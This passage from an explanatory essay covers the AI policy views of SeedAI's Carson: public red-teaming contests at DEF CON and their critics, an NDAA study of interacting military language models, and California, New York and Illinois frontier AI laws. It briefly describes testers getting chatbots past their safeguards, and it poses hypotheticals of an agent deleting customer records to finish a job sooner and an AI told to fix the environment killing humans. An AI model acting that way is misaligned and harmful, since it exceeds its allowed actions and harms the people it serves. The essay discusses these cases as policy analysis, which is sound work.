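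FLARE-AI, an open-source website that isn't a SeedAI project, now does part of that job. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes how anyone can use the site to report a flaw and send the report to developers, government agencies and other bodies that can act on it. The site doesn't turn the reports into rules.

### The objection from a co-organiser

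DEF CON Franklin's *The DEF CON 32 Hackers' Almanack*, a 2025 report by the conference and the University of Chicago, contains a well-known attack on this kind of testing. The editors headed its AI section "AI Red Teaming is Bullshit", but the phrase doesn't appear in the signed excerpt beneath it by Cattell, who had organised the 2023 Challenge with Carson. Cattell's own wording is milder but still blunt: "Public red teaming an AI model is not possible".

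Cattell's reason was that developers don't properly document what their models are supposed to do, so testers can't tell whether a model is malfunctioning or working as intended. For example, NPR's reporter got a chatbot at DEF CON to write a news article about a Great Depression in 1992. The chatbot may have been spreading misinformation or writing fiction on request. The 2024 analysis describes the same problem, that it is "hard to distinguish an attack from acceptable use", in a passage quoted in Axios' *Hackers force AI chatbots to break their own rules* (2024).

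He wanted developers to first state a model's uses and restrictions. Testers would then report where the model departed from that description, with statistics to show that a failure was not a fluke, and developers would run permanent programmes to receive the reports. AI Village tried a version of this at DEF CON in August 2024. The organisers invited 495 hackers to examine OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and a panel from the model's safety programme judged their reports. Participants earned money if they showed that the model's public documentation needed to change, according to *To Err is AI* (2024). AI Village paid 48 people a total of $7,850.

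This is a strong objection to the 2023 format, which collected single examples of bad behaviour, but it doesn't undermine most of Carson's argument. Cattell wrote that a small team at Microsoft, Stanford or NIST would always miss some use of a model, and Carson had said nearly the same thing in 2022. The top earner in the second contest had never heard of model evaluations before the event, so newcomers can do this more demanding work when experts guide them. Carson's proposal needs the documentation Cattell asked for, but Carson said little about it in his Senate comments.

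Singh and colleagues raised a different problem after interviewing 26 people involved in such testing and observing three public events. The public can evaluate systems that companies have already built, but has no direct say in those still in development. Carson wanted communities to have a voice in how AI is made, and a contest held after the main decisions have been made gives them a fairly weak one. The researchers also thought the events helped people learn to use AI while staying alert to its failures.

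### What the public can and can't find

Untrained testers are most useful when they can judge the answer from their own experience. A tenant may notice that a chatbot is wrong about how evictions work locally, and a bilingual speaker might spot an insult that an English-speaking engineer would miss. Wilson similarly told senators on behalf of SeedAI that public testing could expose harms related to demographics and lived experience but did not replace companies' internal tests.

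Some dangers require a very different test. Testing whether a model could break into a company's network, for example, takes a realistic network for it to attack and enough expertise to interpret what it does. Testers may also need a version of the model without its usual protections, which developers have good reason not to release to the public. The summary of the 2023 results that OODA Loop reproduces acknowledges that security sometimes requires testing in private.

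A volunteer with a laptop and 50 minutes can't do that work. Untrained testers can't tell whether a model's instructions for a cyberattack would succeed. The UK AI Security Institute's contest with Gray Swan showed that members of the public can help find out how easily people get past a model's safeguards. Specialists still have to measure what the model could do without those safeguards.

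## How Carson weighs AI risk and what he wants government to do

Carson has worried publicly about AI systems acting against human interests since at least 2022, though he doesn't seem to have said how likely he thinks a catastrophe is. On Tech'ed Up that spring, he predicted that the next big step would be agents, which take a broad instruction and do many things on their own before returning a result. As an example of how this could go wrong, he described an AI that is told to fix the environment and kills all the humans. He said people did not spend "remotely enough energy" on alignment, because a lot of the work was about ethics and harm reduction.

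The distinction is useful because a system can pass a test for one kind of problem and fail badly on the other. A company could check that an agent treats men and women alike but miss that it deletes customers' records to finish a job sooner. The two subjects overlap because someone has to decide which human interests an aligned system should serve. Carson acknowledged this, joking that defining those interests was "fun itself".

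That October he told Quorum's audience that AI was about to break through into technology "we barely understand". He said he would not be "so histrionic" as to claim that the survival of the species was at stake, but "it will not be enjoyable if we screw this one up". A year later, in his Senate comments, he stressed the danger that AI would concentrate wealth and opportunity in a few hands. He mentioned safety several times there but said nothing about extinction or losing control of AI.

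This seems to reflect a change of audience more than a change of mind. The forum was about innovation, and he was presenting SeedAI's views. Carson also told the senators that he had founded SeedAI partly out of concern about concentrated benefits, so that worry would be at least as old as his 2022 remarks on alignment. By February 2025, in the talk that FAR.AI published, he was discussing how AI agents might fail when they interact. He also thought it "great" that Senator Schumer had asked a forum participant for his p(doom), his estimate of the chance that AI ends in catastrophe. Carson gave no estimate of his own, and he did not rank one danger above the other in any of these texts.

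### Existing law, recourse and context

Carson's fullest account of the rules he would like came in the Quorum webinar, when the host asked about the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. He said technology should "unquestionably" be safe and trustworthy. He was unsure about "having a human adjudicator in all circumstances", but thought people should probably have some recourse.

In lending, for example, one rule would make a bank employee decide every application, which is slow and may achieve little if the employee approves whatever the software suggests. The other would let the software decide and give rejected applicants a way to challenge the result, which is cheaper but helps only those who know they have grounds for a challenge. Carson's reliance on existing law for plain discrimination has the same weakness, because a law against biased lending is not much use to someone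 who can't tell that the lender's model was biased.

He also wanted the testing in context that he recommended for less obvious harms to come before any broad rules. His criticism of "any broad mechanism" trails off in the transcript, but he seems to have meant that a rule written without such testing would miss what matters in a hospital or a courtroom. This approach works well for a system with a settled use, but less well for a danger that comes with the model itself, such as skill at breaking into computer networks, because an attacker chooses the context.

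### Open weights and structured access

In 2023, Carson thought open-source developers had a lot to contribute to safety, and he asked senators to enable their "nobler ambitions". But he suggested that if the risks of releasing a model's weights outweighed the benefits, the NAIRR could be a semi-public place to study it. Researchers there could study adversarial fine-tuning, in which someone retrains a model to behave badly, often by stripping out its safeguards.

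He also wanted the NAIRR to support structured access, which lets outsiders use a model under agreed conditions without getting their own copy. The case for structured access is that a developer can withdraw it from a researcher who misuses a model, but can't recall weights once people have downloaded them. A research site would also let universities examine models that developers would otherwise keep private.

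Carson did not say how to judge when the risks are too great or who should decide, so people who want to ban some releases and people who want to leave every release to the developer could both agree with him. A semi-public site would also be a poor substitute for many of the people he wants to help. A college could study a model there, but a small business could not necessarily run it on its own machines or build a product on it. And keeping one American model private does little good if a developer abroad publishes something similar.

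He also proposed that government agencies, research institutions and AI companies share information confidentially. A company is more likely to admit to a dangerous fault if its competitors and the press won't hear about it. But confidentiality might also keep that information from the communities Carson wanted to involve in testing.

### Asking Congress for small things

Carson generally advises people to ask Congress for something small and specific. In the webinar he said "little provisions of law" could have an unusually large effect while AI policy was so new. His examples included changes to how an agency tests a system or which office gets staff. Such provisions could bring progress on big issues without starting a political fight. Few people in Congress had settled views on advanced AI, so he thought patient teaching could sometimes overcome partisanship too.

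Much of his advice was about respecting congressional staff's limited time. He recommended finding people in a member's district who already do what the member wants to encourage, and supporting groups that coordinate work on the subject, such as the AI Caucus. He banned colleagues at Nvidia from telling staff to "please use this as a resource", a phrase he had heard about 50 times a week as a staffer. He said an explanation must first be "crackable" (probably an automated transcription error for "grokkable", meaning easy to grasp) and then accurate. He also recalled his embarrassment when he was his office's AI expert and knew far less than the people briefing him, which is a good reason not to make staff ask basic questions.

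A drawback of this approach is that uncontested provisions may not get close scrutiny, and the easiest ones to pass require nothing of powerful companies. Carson's best example, an amendment to the annual defence law, placed no requirements on AI companies.

### The defence amendment

Carson traced the idea to about 2017, when developers were starting to put language models on top of large streams of data to make recommendations. He and an acquaintance wanted the government to look hard at the security of such systems. They chose the military because it works in contested environments, where an enemy is trying to disrupt or deceive its equipment. They then narrowed their concern to the risks of several language models interacting on top of the systems that help commanders make decisions.

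This was a good question to ask early, because testing each model separately may not reveal what happens when one model uses another's mistaken output and passes the error on, or when an enemy feeds one model false data to mislead the rest.

At first, members of Congress didn't know what Carson was talking about. He and his allies aimed the amendment at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat who had asked about the subject, pushed it forward. It almost passed, but DARPA objected. Carson said the agency avoids questions others have already taken up and dislikes being told what to study. A second attempt the next year also failed.

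By the third year, people had begun to think about AI agents and the Senate was holding its AI Insight Forums. DARPA was still annoyed, so the group directed the amendment at the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) instead, and this time it passed.

Carson gave no section number, but the provision is almost certainly section 1545 of the defence act for fiscal year 2024, which became law on 22 December 2023. U.S. Congress' *FY2024 NDAA, Title XV, Subtitle E ("Artificial Intelligence")* (2023) requires a study of weaknesses in military AI that must cover individual foundation models, interactions among several AI applications, the effects of giving them more agency, and decision support systems "used in a contested environment". These topics are very close to Carson's question, and some of the wording is the same.

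The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Advancement Act of 2023* (2023), a bill from the four senators who ran the forums, contains an earlier version of the study requirement. It put the head of the CDAO in charge of the study and required coordination with DARPA. The final law made the Secretary of Defense responsible, left the CDAO head only the task of briefing Congress on interim findings, and omitted DARPA. It also provided no money for the study and did not require the Pentagon to fix any problems it found. The final report was due by 22 December 2024. In February 2025, Carson said officials were "supposed to write a report" but did not say whether they had.

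Carson's dates are hard to reconcile. He spoke of three years of work, the third in 2023, but also of baffled members of Congress in 2017 and 2018. Three annual attempts ending in 2023 would have begun in 2021, so he may have had the idea several years before anyone offered the amendment. He also said the proposal became a "live ball" after the forums. But the senators introduced their bill on 17 October 2023, about a week before the forum where he spoke, so his appearance there can't explain how the study got into the bill.

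Carson learned shortly before the 2025 talk that DARPA had started a programme on the same problem. He credited this "in large part" to his group's three years of pushing, but also said that DARPA had moved ahead without his knowledge. Both could be true, since an agency can resent an amendment and still take up the idea. But DARPA had plenty of other reasons to study language models by then, including the release of ChatGPT. This part of the story is even harder to check because Carson never named the programme, so its starting date and aims can't be compared with his account.

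He has a better claim to have influenced the law. His account closely matches section 1545, and few people in Washington were asking the question he describes when he first raised it. But the account is his own, and the public texts name the senators who sponsored the study but not who suggested it to them.

### SB 1047 and the laws that followed

Carson contrasted his amendment with SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from large AI models that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. He thought such bills started with too big a question, like "can we just make a department that looks at foundation models?", and entered a field where private companies already had a lot at stake and knew more than the government did. He named the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz among the opponents who were "really fired up". His criticism was about tactics, and he did not say the bill would have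 done harm.

SB 1047 did propose a new state body, the Board of Frontier Models, so the description is partly fair. But the duties the bill placed on companies were not especially vague. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supported it, argued in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that it mostly required a developer to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it. If he is right, a more specific bill might have met much the same resistance, because companies disliked being bound at all.

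Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, advised supporters of safety rules to learn from the veto and tailor their next efforts. California did roughly that in 2025, when Newsom signed SB 53 by Senator Scott Wiener, who also wrote the vetoed bill. According to MultiState (2025), the law requires developers with at least $500 million in revenue to write detailed safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state.

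Legislators narrowed SB 53 as it moved through the legislature. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, according to an analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). They also made some kinds of incident reportable only if they cause harm, so the state may not hear about near misses. The bill also dropped the outside audits in SB 1047, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*.

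New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, which take effect at the start of 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the payments news site The Paypers, reports that New York gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois went further and restored an audit requirement that California had dropped. From 2028, it will be the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

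California's experience supports Carson's advice to be specific, since the narrower bill passed after the broader one had failed. It gives much less support to his warning about regulating an established industry, because three states now have binding rules for some of the richest companies in the world, and the first set of rules came a year after the veto. By Carson's account, his own amendment took three years to pass, though it only required a study and bound no company.

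Advocates of binding rules can also say that testing and research don't make a company act on what it learns. A developer under pressure to release a model may ignore a worrying result, and existing law usually applies only after someone has been hurt. Waiting for harm may be tolerable with a faulty loan decision, because a court can order compensation, but it is a bad way to deal with a catastrophe of the kind Carson described in 2022. Even a failed bill can be useful, as SB 1047 was in preparing the ground for SB 53.

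Carson's best answer would be that requiring companies to publish safety frameworks is useful only to the extent that the government can judge what the frameworks say. If officials can't tell a sound test from a weak one, a company can meet the requirement without changing what it does. Illinois's audits partly meet this objection, but the state will still need people who can judge the auditors.

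### CAISI, preemption and state capacity

In February 2026 Carson backed a bill to build up some of that expertise in Washington. Senator Young's office's *Future of AI Innovation* (2026) includes his endorsement of the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would give a firm legal basis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. This is the office within the standards agency NIST that works with developers to test advanced models. The bill would also create testbeds shared by NIST, NSF and the Department of Energy. Carson praised it for recognising that the foundation of American AI leadership is "institutional, not just industrial". (The same document quotes Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, who is a different person.)

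CAISI is more or less a government office that looks at foundation models, an idea Carson had called too broad a year earlier. He could fairly reply that the office already existed and that the bill gave it specific tasks. But he doesn't say in the endorsement whether CAISI should be able to demand access to a model or delay its release, and another supporter quoted in the document describes the bill's standards and safety mechanisms as voluntary.

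Congress has since considered a stronger plan, the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in draft in June 2026. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it would require large frontier developers to publish assessments of their models' risks and hire independent auditors certified by CAISI. Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) reported that it would also let the federal government override state AI laws for three years. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft's safety framework the best yet proposed at the federal level, but judged that preemption on this scale would make the bill do more harm than good.

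Carson doesn't appear to have taken a public position on preemption, and his other views could support either side. His preference for testing before broad rules might make him wary of several states regulating the same models, but his belief that different communities notice different harms is a reason to let states act. Wiener argues, according to Broadband Breakfast, that Washington can't reasonably decline to regulate AI and also tell the states to do nothing. The June draft partly addresses this by offering federal rules in exchange for preemption.

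In March 2026 Carson discussed longer-term policy with Caleb Watney of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, on *Scaling Laws*, a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare (Frazier, Watney and Carson, 2026). According to the published summary, they covered research funding, public computing, immigration and expertise in Congress. These are all parts of state capacity, a government's ability to carry out its plans. The summary argues that such "boring" subjects may matter more than headline-grabbing rules, and that many failures of AI governance may be failures of institutions rather than intent.

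That sounds like Carson, but the publisher wrote it, and the page is carelessly edited. It gives Watney two different employers and misspells his name in the title. Carson's endorsement of the CAISI bill that February is better evidence that he thinks institutions deserve more attention. His defence story also illustrates the problem. He said that when Congress took up the amendment, the government had "not even begun" to deal with interacting language models.

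CAISI's recent history suggests that expertise alone isn't enough. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes an office with the right skills but too little money, authority or influence. CAISI played only a marginal part in the administration's decisions to put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and to delay OpenAI's GPT 5.6. The bill Carson endorsed would make the office harder to abolish, but officials could still make similar decisions without CAISI.
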